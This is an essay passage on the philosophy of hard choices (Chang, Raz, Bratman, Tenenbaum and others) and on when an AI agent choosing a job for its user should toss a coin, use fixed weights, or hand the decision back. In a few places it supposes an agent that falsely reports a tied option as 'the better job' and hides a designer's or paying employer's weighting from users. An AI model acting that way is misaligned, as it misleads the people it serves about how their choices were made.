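If people could create reasons by willing, they could apparently make something worth doing just by deciding that it was. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Michael Bratman raised the problem for intentions. If intending to do something were itself a reason to do it, a person could make a foolish plan less foolish by adopting it. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) cites Bratman and calls the problems with intention-based reasons insurmountable. She therefore has to explain how willing a fact to be a reason differs from intending.

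Chang can't defend her account by appealing to consistency. Broome has argued that people who believe they ought to do something are rationally required either to intend to do it or to drop the belief. That requirement gives them no reason to do one instead of the other. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, points out that such a requirement cannot rescue Chang's account, because it would come from a general principle of rationality and not from the person's will. If the belief had no basis, acting on it would only be more bootstrapping. If Mara resolves that craft matters most, it would be inconsistent to keep that resolution and take B, but she could consistently either take A or give up the resolution. An agent that randomly raised the weight it gives craft would also be consistent in accepting A.

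Chang's main reply is that people can create reasons only within the limits set by their given reasons, so nobody can make a foolish or wicked plan the right one. In 2009 she held that the Mafioso could not create any reason to harm his rival. In 2013 she allowed that he could create one, because his given reasons might outweigh it by an indeterminate amount, but held that the new reason could never change what he ought to do. She thinks this is harmless, since reasons are easy to come by.

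This limits the damage that bootstrapping could do, but doesn't explain how it could work in the remaining cases. In Chang's analogy, a bad painter would probably fail to paint a forest from nothing, but might produce a beautiful picture by colouring in a master's outline. A limited power might likewise achieve more than an unlimited one. But the outline contributes much of the picture's beauty, whereas a will-based reason is meant to get all its force from the will.

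This objection would defeat Chang's version of the case for human choice. If Mara's willing makes A no more worth taking than it was, her commitment gives her no new reason, and the argument for leaving the decision to her needs another account of what her choosing adds. The objection does not apply to the more modest idea that commitments have good effects. Perhaps people get more out of work they stand behind. Mara would then have an ordinary given reason to take A once she had committed to it, and her willing would not have created that reason out of nothing. That may be all Broome has in mind when he supposes she could make closeness to her family more valuable for her.

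### Arbitrariness

When Mara wills that her craft be a reason, she has no reason to will this of her craft rather than of closeness to her family. Chang accepts this, and even says that such willing is by its nature not guided by reasons. It is therefore hard to see how a commitment differs from a coin toss, since Mara might be picking a reason arbitrarily instead of picking a job arbitrarily.

In reply, Chang imagines a world in which the only practical reasons concern whether to tie one's shoelaces with a single or a double loop, and those reasons have run out. Someone could make the efficiency of the single loop a reason, or the symmetry of the double loop. Her reason would be arbitrary, but nobody would mind. Chang concludes that people object to arbitrary reasons only when these would justify something terrible, as the Mafioso's would if he could create whatever reasons he liked. This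 is a good answer to Cohen, but it doesn't help to distinguish Mara's commitment from an agent's coin toss, because both jobs are permissible and so the coin toss can't justify anything terrible either.

Chang thinks people can have given reasons to commit instead of tossing a coin, for example that it is good to exercise one's agency, or to control what one has most reason to do instead of leaving it to chance. But she thinks it makes no sense to ask what reason a person has for committing to one thing over another, and compares this with asking what reason someone has to flinch instead of laughing when startled. The comparison is not entirely helpful, since a flinch is a reflex and a commitment has to be up to the person, as Chang acknowledges. She also allows that an observer could sensibly say that someone had more reason to commit to something else.

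A commitment does differ from a coin toss in how it affects later choices. A shopper has no reason to keep the can she picked, but if Mara has committed firmly enough to her craft, she has most reason to turn down B even if it is slightly improved. But she could also toss a coin to decide what to commit to, and then commit to her craft if the coin picks it. No reason would have guided her commitment anyway, so it isn't clear why using a coin should make her new reason weaker.

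If that is right, the agent could toss the coin for Mara, accept A, and leave her to commit to it afterwards. Signing a contract would probably give her more given reason to keep A than to leave it, but not by any exact amount, so Chang's rules would still let her add a will-based reason. She would end up with the same job and the same reasons as if she had committed to A first, but her commitment wouldn't have determined which job she got. The case for handing the choice to her therefore needs both the claim that commitments create reasons and the claim that the commitment should come first and settle the choice. Chang's remarks about agency and control have to support the second claim.

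### Triggering

Promises give people reasons, but Chang thinks they are not the source of those reasons. If Mara promises to wash a neighbour's car, she has a reason to wash it because of the principle that people have a reason to do what they have promised, which held before she promised anything. Her promise only triggers the principle. Chang cites David Enoch among the philosophers who give this explanation of how an act of will can result in a reason. Commitments might work the same way. If a standing principle gives anyone who has put herself behind something a reason to pursue it, Mara's will would not be the source of her reason.

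Chang replies that this would leave out a special kind of freedom. A boulder that falls onto a path gives a walker a reason to swerve, and a man who punches someone in the nose gives himself a reason to make amends. Principles explain both reasons. The man was free not to throw the punch, or to do something else that would have given him different reasons, but he had no say in what the punch gave him reason to do. If commitments worked the same way, Mara would have only this ordinary freedom. She could choose which principle to trigger, but the principle would determine what reason she got. Chang's point helps explain why the power to ground reasons would be worth having, but it isn't evidence that anyone has it.

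Chang gives a more direct argument in *Hard Choices*. To commit is to will that something be a reason, and people who do this presuppose that they can succeed, much as someone who stipulates the meaning of a new word presupposes that she can give it one. Given this presupposition, she finds it highly implausible that the resulting reasons would come from a principle independent of the will. But something similar could happen at a wedding. A couple who believed that their vows alone made them married, when in fact the law did, would still be married despite their mistake.

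For Mara, it hardly matters whether the triggering objection is right. If her commitment triggers a principle, she still gains a reason she did not have before, and only by committing, so the objection restates the case for human choice in other terms. But it does matter which principle is triggered. A principle about what people commit themselves to requires Mara to make a commitment. A principle that people have a reason to stay in a job once they have it would apply just as well if her agent had accepted the job by tossing a coin.

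### Taking it back

Chang allows that a person can undo a commitment, even in the next moment, if she can no longer put herself behind it. Someone who stops being committed to her husband George may owe him alimony, but that is a given reason, triggered by her marriage vows and the divorce. Her will-based reason is gone. It may seem that a reason she can drop so easily never bound her.

In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang replies that people can lose given reasons just as suddenly. Someone who wakes up with long-term depression may lose her passion for philosophy, the good that studying it would have done her, and her commitment to it, all at once. Nobody would say that her passion had never given her a reason. People can also get rid of given reasons on purpose, for example by spending so much time with an environmental group that a new passion replaces the old one. This normally takes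 time, but Chang imagines a pill or an app that removes a desire instantly. She finds it hard to believe that such a small difference in how someone loses a reason could determine whether it had ever bound her.

A commitment can also keep someone from switching to her disadvantage while it lasts. Suppose that on Monday Mara commits to her craft strongly enough to put A ahead at every permissible weight, and turns down B. When she is offered the slightly worse version of B on Tuesday, A is still ahead, so she has no reason to switch. If she has changed her commitment overnight, she may still switch to her disadvantage, as Chang accepts. But Chang suggests that someone who kept changing what she willed from one minute to the next would not be unified enough to count as an agent.

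The pill example shows that a reason doesn't have to be permanent, but it must be able to count against what a person does. A commitment to exercise should count against staying in bed. Schaab objects that if staying in bed simply withdraws the commitment, nobody can ever act against a commitment. A standard that a person could not conceivably fall short of would not be a standard, so will-based reasons would not be reasons.

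Schaab's remedy draws on Stephen Darwall's work on the demands people make of one another. If Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, she can demand that he move, and his ignoring the demand is clearly different from her withdrawing it. Schaab proposes that to commit is to make such a demand on oneself. A person who gives up philosophy lets herself down if she still holds herself to it, but not if she has released herself from it. On this view, a commitment creates an obligation to oneself and not merely a reason. The obligation has moral limits, so some immoral commitments would create no reason at all.

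Chang may not need this remedy. If Jane becomes a painter while still committed to financial security, she seems to act against that commitment. Schaab anticipates that Chang might separate committing from deciding, and objects that Chang doesn't explain how someone could decide against something without ceasing to will it as a reason. That is a fair complaint about the theory, but people do skip a run and feel they have failed at something they still care about, so the distinction seems real.

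Neither the ease of withdrawing a commitment nor Schaab's criticism undermines the case for handing the decision to Mara. Schaab accepts that people can give themselves reasons by committing, but disagrees with Chang about what committing involves. If Schaab is right, the agent can't commit for Mara, because she has to hold herself to account. But by committing, she would also take on an obligation she could fail to meet. If she takes A for the sake of her craft and then neglects that craft, she may have grounds for guilt that she would not have had if a coin toss had decided.

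### Pettit's alternative

In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang rejects three dogmas: that things can be good or right without qualification, that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good, and that all reasons are given. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *On Three Dogmas of Normativity*, joins her in rejecting the first two but not the third, and he does not accept will-based reasons. He supports her on the first two with a story about how creatures like humans would come to have values.

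In this story, people need to rely on one another, so each has to convince the others that she is reliable. If Mara merely reports that she seems to want to help, she can later say that she misread her own mind. If she instead avows the desire, say by calling it fair to help, she gives up that excuse. This makes her more believable, but it is risky, so she had better do it only for things that attract her in every mood, which are her values. As her avowals accumulate, she builds a self that other people rely on, and that she relies on when she makes private resolutions.

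Pettit grants that this self shapes how much weight a person gives to her various values, which is close to what Chang means by putting oneself behind something. But he doesn't think it plays the same part as values in giving people reasons, or that it is under the control of the will. People build it as a by-product of avowals they make for other purposes, and they can't abandon it whenever they like. Chang's claim that someone can undo a commitment in the next moment seems right about a new resolution to learn the piano, but Pettit's view seems closer to the truth about a person devoted to her craft for twenty years.

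Pettit's account would still give Mara some reason to speak for herself, because an agent's tie-break adds nothing to the self that she and other people rely on. But it leaves less for her to settle when she chooses. Her past avowals may already have narrowed the weights she can reasonably give to craft and family. If the remaining range is 0.6 to 0.7, A is the better job for her, and an agent that knew her history well enough could work that out without asking her to commit to anything.

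## Can a person's choice matter even if it creates no new reason?

If the bootstrapping objection defeats Chang's account, the case for leaving the decision to Mara has to rest on something else that her choosing adds and her agent couldn't. Several philosophers offer accounts of choice that don't rely on will-based reasons. Others think the search is misguided, because one job is in fact better and Mara only has to find out which.

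### Sartre's student

One of the best-known hard choices in philosophy comes from a lecture by Jean-Paul Sartre, *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946). During the German occupation of France, a student asked Sartre for advice. According to the LitCharts study guide to the lecture, the Germans had killed the student's brother, and his father had left the family to collaborate with them. The student could stay with his mother, who had no other comfort, or leave to fight with the Free French.

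Sartre thought no moral doctrine could settle whether his student should stay with his mother or leave to fight beside his countrymen. A Christian should love his neighbour, but the student could do that either way. The student suggested going by how strongly he felt about his mother. Sartre answered that he could only know whether he loved her enough to stay once he had stayed. Sartre told him that he was free and would have to invent an answer.

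The student's distress doesn't prove that his options were incomparable. James Griffin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites, pointed out that people can lose something irreplaceable even when one option is clearly better. If the options were incomparable, the student would still, on Sartre's view, make himself a devoted son or a soldier by what he did. Sartre believed that a person first exists and "only afterwards defines himself", in the translation that World History Encyclopedia quotes. He also held that people create their values by choosing, which is bolder than anything Chang claims, and anyone who doubts her view will doubt his. But even if Sartre was wrong about values, Mara could shape who she becomes by taking A without making A any more worth taking.

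Self-making may not require Mara to select A herself. In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre wrote that a conscript who could have deserted and didn't has chosen the war. By the same reasoning, if her agent tosses a coin and accepts A, and Mara turns up for work every Monday, she has chosen A. Self-making would then be possible with almost any way of selecting the job, so it would give her agent little reason to consult her first.

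Sartre's remarks about advice are more helpful. He said that someone who goes to a priest for advice has already chosen the priest and has a fair idea of what the priest will say. Mara has no idea which option a random number will lead to. She at least chooses to leave the decision to chance if she knowingly uses one, but not if her agent uses one without telling her.

### Raz on reasons and the will

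Raz holds that the will plays its own role in choice without creating reasons. In *Incommensurability and agency* (1999), he contrasts two conceptions of how people act. On the "rationalist" conception, a person typically does something because she thinks she has the strongest reason to do it. On the "classical" conception, which Raz favours, her reasons typically make several options eligible and she chooses one of them. *Charity or char*, a review of his work in Times Higher Education, gives the example of someone with a modest pay rise who could either give more to charity or employ a cleaner. On Raz's view, this person could face exactly the same situation twice and rationally choose differently.

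Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* reconstructs Raz's argument that people's reasons normally leave several options open. Only desires could plausibly supply enough reasons to single out one option most of the time, and Raz denies that desires are reasons. A rationalist would object that people would then find their own choices baffling, as if the choices had merely happened to them. Raz replies that something besides reasons can help explain a choice. It may be a want in what he calls the "thick" sense, an attachment that a person's reasons permit but do not require.

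Elson doubts that people always have such an attachment. He says he often plumps for an option without coming to want it more, and sees afterwards that he could just as well have chosen the other. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, doubts that Raz needs to posit one. Raz and the rationalist both assume that a complete explanation of an action must include why the person did that instead of something else. Bridges imagines asking a friend why she drove downtown. "To get a haircut" can be a complete answer, even though she could have taken the train. Similarly, Mara could explain that she took A to practise her craft, and her explanation would be complete without a further act of will. An agent that selected A with a random number couldn't explain its selection this way, because it would have been just as ready to select B.

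Raz describes how people normally act, and it doesn't follow that acting this way is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also associates him with the idea that incomparable options let people exercise their wills instead of responding to reasons like automatons. But if these options are as common as he thinks, Mara exercises her will whenever she decides how to spend a Sunday. She would lose little by giving up one such occasion, unless choosing a job is special in some way.

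### Policies and cares

Choosing a job differs from choosing how to spend a Sunday partly because more later decisions depend on it. Bratman, who raised the bootstrapping problem for intentions, thinks people govern their lives partly through policies about how much weight to give various considerations. If Mara makes it her policy to give craft a weight of at least 0.6, A has the higher total at every weight left in her range. A still scores (8, 4), so her policy settles how she will reason without adding to A's value.

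On Bratman's view, reasonable people can have different policies and can revise them, but while a person has a policy, consistency requires her to reason in line with it. If the slightly worse version of B arrives on Tuesday, Mara will turn it down. Ferrero (2010), in *Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, similarly describes decisions as guiding a person's later conduct without physically forcing it.

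The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Broome's simpler explanation of why Mara should turn down the worse offer. Someone who chooses law over music has also decided against any worse career in music. She may change her mind, even to her disadvantage, as long as she disowns the earlier decision, but it would be puzzling if she endorsed both at once. If an agent rejected B for Mara on Monday and accepted the worse version on Tuesday, she couldn't sensibly endorse both decisions.

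A policy can guide Mara's later choices only if she adopts it herself. If the agent gives craft more weight in its own calculations, that settles which job she gets, but she may be no clearer about whether to give up a free weekend for her craft. As with a commitment, though, she could adopt the policy after the agent has accepted A. The encyclopedia also reports Nien-hê Hsieh's suggestion that a career may succeed only if the person comes to appreciate the reasons in its favor. Mara could come to appreciate those after the agent has accepted A, too.

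Harry Frankfurt thinks the moment of choice matters even less. For him, someone who cares about a thing guides her life by it and is hurt when it is harmed. Like Chang, he thinks caring gives people reasons, but he denies that people can start to care just by deciding to. They may find that they can't bring themselves to act against what they care about. Frankfurt's example is Luther declaring that he could do no other. Sartre's student might have resolved to join the Free French and then found that he couldn't leave his mother.

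If Frankfurt is right, Mara's choice may matter mainly because it shows her what she cares about. She may learn how much her family means to her only when she has the contract for A in front of her. If the agent signs it, she could still learn this in her first lonely month, but finding out then would be worse for her. She also has some indirect influence over what she cares about. Elson considers the view that all reasons come from desires. If it is indeterminate which of two things a person has more reason to do, he says, she may see a therapist who will strengthen her desire for one, or a colleague who will strengthen her desire for the other. But he thinks she has no duty to see either, and that drifting is often respectable.

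### Working out what an option is for

In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum (2024) gives a more direct reason for Mara to think the choice through. He distinguishes painful choices from ones that call for a lot of thought. Running over a raccoon to save a child is painful, but the driver hardly needs to deliberate. A couple may have to think hard about whether to file a joint tax return, even if they don't much mind which they choose. The puzzle is why a choice between incomparable options should call for any thought once a person knows that both are permissible.

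Tenenbaum's example is Mary, an academic who has helped many colleagues decide whether to retire early. She has always concluded that their options were on a par, and her own situation is much like theirs. So she can be practically certain, before she considers the merits, that either option would be permissible. It would still be bizarre for her just to go for one. Chang would say this is because Mary has yet to create a reason. Tenenbaum doubts this explanation, because Mary would go on thinking about her grandchild, her students and her savings exactly as if she were still looking for the better option.

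His own explanation relies on what he calls the Kantian condition, that a rational person must choose an option for reasons that actually justify choosing it. Mary knows that some reasons would justify retiring early, but she doesn't know that hers do. Suppose she retires to live near her family in Minnesota. She has been deleting the administration's emails, so she doesn't know that she could now keep her job and work from there. Her reason for retiring is "defeated", because by staying on she could have had the same time with her family and more money. The same decision might have been justified if she had retired to write a novel.

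Tenenbaum supports the condition with a puzzle from Caspar Hare. A man can save only one of two boxes from a fire. One holds a portrait of his grandmother and the other his son's yearbook, and the two are incomparable for him. If the portrait's box has $100 attached, he may still save the yearbook. If he can't remember which box holds which item, he should take the one with the money, even though he would be free to leave it if he knew what it held. Tenenbaum's explanation is that the man can give up $100 for the sake of the yearbook only if he knows where it is.

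The condition applies to Mara too. If she chose A in order to be near her family, her ground would be defeated, because B is nearer. Her craft is a better ground, but she may have to be more specific about it. If she wants time at a lathe, and B's employer opens its workshop to staff at weekends, B might give her both that and nearness to her family. It isn't obvious when she has checked enough.

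An agent could do much of this checking for Mary, and might do it better than she would. But if she hasn't decided whether she would be retiring for her family or for a novel, the agent can't look up the answer.

Tenenbaum also describes Jeri, who lives by a planner's instructions. The planner reasons much better than Jeri but explains very little. Jeri takes the career the planner recommends, and marries and divorces on its advice. Something seems badly wrong with this life. Tenenbaum argues that if understanding one's own choices were just one good among many, a good enough planner could make up for its absence, but it seems that none could. The example is persuasive, but Jeri hands over everything and gets almost no explanation, whereas Mara hands over one choice and her agent could tell her exactly what the advantages of each job are. She would then understand her situation as well as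 anyone, whichever of them chose.

Elson thinks deliberation between incomparable options needs no special explanation, because it has benefits and drawbacks like any other activity. He kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding what looked like the best one, partly for reassurance. At the supermarket he inspects the avocados but not the bananas, because avocados are more likely to be bad. Tenenbaum would answer that this explains why Mary *may* deliberate, but not why she would be wrong not to. Yet Elson could also count the mistake in Tenenbaum's Minnesota example as an ordinary drawback of thinking too little. The two disagree more about Jeri, whose planner takes on the burden of deliberating and gets good results.

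### If one of the jobs is better after all

Donald Regan rejected the starting point of all these accounts, attributing apparent incomparability to ignorance. Elson notes that Regan's version of the view concerned goodness as G. E. Moore understood it. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject incomparability because of the logic of words like "better" and "tastier". If the lasagna is extremely tasty and the ravioli isn't, the lasagna must be tastier. They argue that a general rule best explains why such inferences are valid: when two things can both be ranked for some quality, either one has more of it or they have it equally.

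In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) apply the rule to preferences, arguing that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more. They note that an Irish speaker who prefers tea to coffee says, word for word, that tea "is better with me" than coffee. In the small-improvement test, Mara seems to like A+ no more than B, and B no more than A. By the logic of "more", she would then like A+ no more than A, which is false. So she must like A+ more than B or B more than A, and she has confused not knowing her preference with not having one. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl conclude that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do.

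If they are right, Mara has only evidence to contribute. An agent that had read ten years of her messages might have more evidence than she does, and might do her a disservice by handing the decision back. It is easier to believe that people don't know which career they prefer than that they don't know whether they prefer sorbet or apple pie. But even if one job is better, Mara and the agent may both be unable to find out which. One of them will then have to guess, and who should do so is still an open question.

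### Would a coin toss do as well?

Suppose Mara tosses a coin herself and stands by the result. Whether she loses anything depends on where the value of choosing lies.

| Account | Where the value lies | A coin toss she endorses | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartre | The life she makes by acting | Almost as good, since she chose to toss it and acts on the result | Covered |
| Raz | The act of selecting | She gives up one use of her will | Covered |
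| Bratman | Settled priorities that guide later decisions | As good, if she adopts matching priorities | Covered if they form a pattern |
| Frankfurt | Caring about what she has | As good, if she comes to care | Covered only if she cares |
| Tenenbaum | Acting on grounds that justify the choice | As good, if she has thought first | Mostly not covered |
| Regan | Getting the better option | As good as any other guess | Covered if searching is worth the effort |

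Mara could toss a coin and still satisfy Tenenbaum's condition. She would first work out that she would take A for her craft and B for her family, and check that neither ground is defeated. She would then have a justifying ground however the coin landed. A coin can also help with Frankfurt's problem, since people sometimes discover what they were hoping for when they see the result. The toss itself is a loss only on an account that places the value in the act of selecting.

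Small choices make it hard to accept that selecting is valuable whenever options are incomparable. Elson imagines two bunches of bananas at the same price, one in slightly better condition and the other bigger. They may well be incomparable, but nobody should weigh them and take notes to decide between them. If selecting were always valuable in such cases, an agent would have to consult Mara about her bananas. Accounts of why a job is different point to the years that follow, but she can live those years well after a coin toss.

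### A claim to decide how to decide

The case for leaving the decision to Mara can therefore rest on her authority, even if her choosing makes neither job more valuable. If both jobs are permissible as far as anyone can tell, and Mara will have to live with the result, then she gets to decide how the choice is made. This is probably the weakest premise that still supports asking her. It doesn't require her to create a reason, think deeply or end up happier. It holds even if Regan is right, provided that neither Mara nor the agent can find the better job.

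Mara has authority over easy choices too, but it still matters that her options are incomparable, because she may not have decided between them yet. Suppose she tells her agent to accept the better job. If one of them is better, the agent only has to carry out her decision, but if neither is, she hasn't made one yet. If she told it to accept either job, she may have made a decision, depending on whether she foresaw that the offers might turn out this way. If the agent isn't sure whether she has decided, it can ask her.

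Getting Mara's approval afterwards would not be enough either. She might be content with A and stand behind it for the rest of her career, but her claim is to have a say while both jobs are still open. Once the agent has accepted A and the employer offering B has hired someone else, she can no longer give a different answer.

This weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion, that the agent must offer Mara the decision about the jobs. She can use her authority by committing to A, tossing a coin, or telling the agent to pick. She can also give it standing permission to buy whichever bananas it likes. If she declines to decide about the jobs, the premise gives the agent no reason to insist, or to think she has lost anything by letting it choose.

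## What does an AI's arbitrary tie-break leave out?

Suppose Mara declines to decide between her two job offers, so her agent tosses a coin and accepts A. She used her authority by leaving the decision to the agent, and neither job was better, so she may seem to have lost nothing. Two years later her employer closes, and the agent finds her two new offers. C scores 7 for craft and 5 for closeness to her family, while D scores 5 for craft and 7 for closeness.

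| Weight on craft | C (7, 5) | D (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The coin toss gave Mara a job but didn't change how much her craft or her family mattered to her. Unless two years in job A have changed that, any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is still permissible, and the choice between C and D is also hard. If she had instead committed to her craft, and that had narrowed the permissible weights to between 0.6 and 0.7, her commitment would have settled both choices, because A has a higher total than B throughout that range, and C has a higher total than D. The commitment might have been as arbitrary as a coin toss when she made it, but it would have applied to the later choice too.

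Mara could still have made that commitment after the toss, but the toss didn't prompt her to think about why she was taking the job.

An agent that infers Mara's preferences from her past choices could make things worse. Economists often reason this way. In an example from Wang, a consumer takes three apples and four oranges when she could have afforded five apples and two oranges, and the economist concludes that she prefers the first bundle. The method assumes that her preferences are complete, so it cannot account for a choice that expresses no preference. An agent using it would see in its records that Mara took A over B, infer that her weight on craft is above 4/7, and accept C without asking her. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have inferred a weight between 0.4 and 4/7. At the midpoint of that range, about 0.49, D comes out slightly ahead. Either way, a coin toss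 from two years earlier would determine her second job as well as her first.

The agent can avoid this mistake by recording its own coin tosses as such. But if Mara privately tosses a coin and tells the agent to accept A, its records will look the same as if she had committed to her craft.

Narrowing the weights is only a way to picture commitment. On Chang's account, Mara's given reasons stay the same and she adds a new one. A narrower range of weights is closer to what Bratman calls a policy. Her commitment may also be more specific than a score for craft can show. If she chose A to learn to build violins, and neither C nor D involves violins, her second choice might be as hard as her first.

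### Random tie-breaks and fixed weights

An agent can choose arbitrarily without using chance. If its designer fixes the weight on craft at 0.5, the agent always accepts B and falsely reports it as the better job, as it would at the midpoint of 0.55. It also gives C and D a total of 6 each and falsely reports them as equally good.

Wang describes planning software for self-driving cars that combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single score. Engineers set the weight of each factor by running test scenarios. They choose the weights for practical reasons, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

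A fixed weight's one advantage over a coin toss is consistency. An agent that always uses 0.5 will never turn down B and later accept a worse version of it. But an agent that tosses coins could avoid this too by refusing any offer worse than one it has already turned down. It could also tell Mara truthfully that it found neither job better.

The difference matters more when many people use the same agent. Suppose a million people face Mara's choice with the same range of permissible weights. A coin would send about half of them to each kind of job, while a fixed weight of 0.5 would send them all to B. The coin wouldn't obviously serve them better. If 700,000 of them would have committed to their families, the fixed weight gives all 700,000 the job that fits that commitment, while a coin gives only about 500,000 of the million a job that fits theirs. But under the fixed weight, the 300,000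 who would have committed to their craft all get the job that doesn't fit, and the agent tells them that B was the better job. They would have little reason to suspect that a designer's setting had decided the matter.

In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares an AI that forces a ranking on hard choices with well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a certain girl and move to a certain city. None of these has to be a bad choice, but a child who went along with all of them would become the person the parents wanted. According to the interview, forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and this distortion becomes misalignment when AI systems act on it at scale. The comparison with parents works best for an agent that makes many choices for one person, such as the one that turned Mara into a specialist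 by always taking the first assignment on a list. An agent that makes one choice for each of a million people doesn't shape any one life that much. The main loss is that their lives become less varied, which none of them could see by looking at her own case.

### Is it ever permissible to toss a coin?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that it is never "intrinsically permissible" to toss a coin between options on a par, meaning that the relation between the options never justifies a toss. Extrinsic considerations, such as saving time, may still justify one.

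She thinks a toss is always intrinsically permissible when the difficulty comes instead from uncertainty, strict incomparability or vagueness. An agent following her rule would therefore need to know which explanation of Mara's difficulty is right, and philosophers haven't agreed on that.

Wang's example of a choice between two holidays is a problem for the thesis. Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture, Lisbon is cheaper, and neither is better overall. Tossing a coin seems appropriate here, although it would seem wrong for Sartre's student. Yet the holiday choice is hard in the same sense as the student's, since a small discount on the flight to Lisbon needn't settle it.

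Chang could reply that the toss is permissible only for an extrinsic reason, namely that a holiday isn't worth much deliberation. This would also explain why, in 2009, she found it fine to pick arbitrarily between two dinners. She seems to have become stricter since then, as Cherwell reports that she rejects a coin toss between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream. But if she allows extrinsic reasons, her thesis rules out very little by itself. An AI can almost always save its user some time by tossing, so a designer would need to know how much time saved is enough to justify it.

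We can test this reply by removing the extrinsic reasons. Suppose a traveller has a free afternoon, enjoys comparing cities and would lose nothing by deliberating. Tossing a coin still seems fine. Chang could say that the traveller misses a chance to become someone who stands behind her love of architecture, which may be true but hardly makes the toss impermissible. In the interview, Chang says only that drifting "would be a shame", and she considers it rational.

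Someone who follows a coin looks much like a drifter, since she intentionally takes an option without standing behind it. Chang might answer that the drifter at least has a reason for what she takes, such as pleasing her parents. But Mara has a reason too, because A is the better job for her craft, however she came to take it. Unless there is some other difference, Chang's thesis seems too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that someone who tosses a coin passes up a chance to commit, and that this matters more when more of her later life depends on the choice.

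### What people think of coin tosses

Surveys suggest that most people judge coin tosses roughly this way, by how much is at stake. In *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) asked 146 people online to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study where they couldn't say which was better. The researchers then added an imaginary 5 per cent discount to one of the two. They classed the choice as hard for people who still found neither option better, and as simple for those who now preferred the discounted one. The table shows how many people in each group thought a coin toss would be an appropriate way to make the original choice.

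| Options | Simple choice | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 of 33 | 11 of 21 |
| Events | 18 of 24 | 11 of 14 |
| Courses of study | 14 of 25 | 15 of 29 |

None of the differences between the two groups is statistically significant. The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. 62 of 83 people accepted a coin toss between two countries to live in for a year, but only 39 of 78 did when the stay was 25 years.

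Chang's thesis is about what people should do, so a survey can't refute it. The comparison between hard and simple choices is also weaker than it looks, because the small-improvement test works only if people regard the improvement as an improvement. In a parallel study with the same three kinds of options, only 26 of the 64 people in the hard group said that an option was better with the discount than without it. Some of the others may have thought the two original options equally good and the discount too small to matter. The result about countries doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to the two lengths of stay at random. In companion experiments, Messerli and Reuter found that people did not treat the options in some hard cases as strictly incomparable, and suggest that parity or rough equality fits the answers better. Chang's view of what hard choices are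 may therefore be closer to ordinary opinion than her view of how to make them.

People object much more to deciding by coin toss when lives are at stake. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, described a car crash that had critically injured a 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who caused it. The hospital had one free intensive care unit. Of 61 students who judged the arguments for saving each patient, 59 per cent thought they were equally strong. But of 58 other students who were asked what the doctors should do, only 17 per cent chose a coin toss. For a donated kidney, the corresponding figures were 53 and 26 per cent. But when two friends had to choose between a play and a concert, 42 per cent judged the arguments equal and 52 per cent accepted a coin toss.

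People may refuse the coin because they hope to find a reason that settles the matter, but the evidence is mixed. In one version of the story, a third doctor asked whether there was any better method than a coin, and acceptance rose from 23 to 40 per cent, which fits this explanation. In another version, the victims were two middle-aged women, so there was little reason to favour either one. People still rated the coin's acceptability at about 3 out of 10, as they did when the victims were a young man and an older woman.

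It is hard to treat the dislike of coin flips as evidence that people want to commit, because there is little to commit to when the options are two similar strangers. The students who refused the coin also had to name somebody to save, and many of them probably had no stronger argument for that person than for the other and may simply have picked one.

Keren and Teigen suggest that people also dislike using a coin because it takes away their control, reminds them of gambling, and can't justify the decision or be held accountable for it. They also found people more averse to an actual coin than to the general idea of using a random device. If this is true of Mara, she might accept a "tie-break" from her agent that she would reject if she watched it toss a coin.

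### The case for letting the machine decide

Some choices must be made too quickly for a person to commit to an option. A self-driving car selects a path many times during a journey, and its passengers can't commit to one path over another in a fraction of a second. Even when there is more time, an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions a week would be of little use if it stopped to ask about each one.

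Randomness can also be fairer. If several people have equal claims to something only one can have, a lottery gives them equal chances and prevents favouritism. Mara is deciding mainly about her own life, so she doesn't need a lottery to settle competing claims. But an employer might pay the agent's developer to favour its offers, and a coin toss that Mara could check would protect her from this better than a hidden weighting.

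The philosopher John Danaher goes further and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that machines can relieve people of some of their worst choices. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between moral obligations or values that no decision can fully resolve. Whichever side a person takes, she leaves undone something she had reason to do, and may go on regretting it. Mara's choice might be tragic if she had promised to look after her parents but also owed it to an apprentice to keep practising her craft.

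Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it isn't tragic, which he calls illusionism, make the choice and live with the consequences, or delegate it. Delegating to other people may only move the distress to them. His example is the content moderators who look at traumatic posts so that other Facebook users don't have to. He assumes that present-day machines feel no such distress, but delegating to them lowers the burden only if people accept a "responsibility gap", in which neither the machine nor anyone else is responsible for the machine's decision.

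Tossing a coin seems to offer the same relief as delegating a hard choice to a machine. Danaher considers this objection, using the example of three sailors who draw lots because their raft can carry only two. He answers that machines are useful for running large lotteries, and that many tragic choices call for reasoning instead. Dividing money between hospitals, for instance, involves more considerations than any person could keep in mind. This is a good reason to let a machine weigh them. But if two options turn out to be incomparable, the machine still has to select one, and a lottery could do that just as well. If a fixed weight obscures this step and the machine's output presents one option as the best, delegation turns into illusionism.

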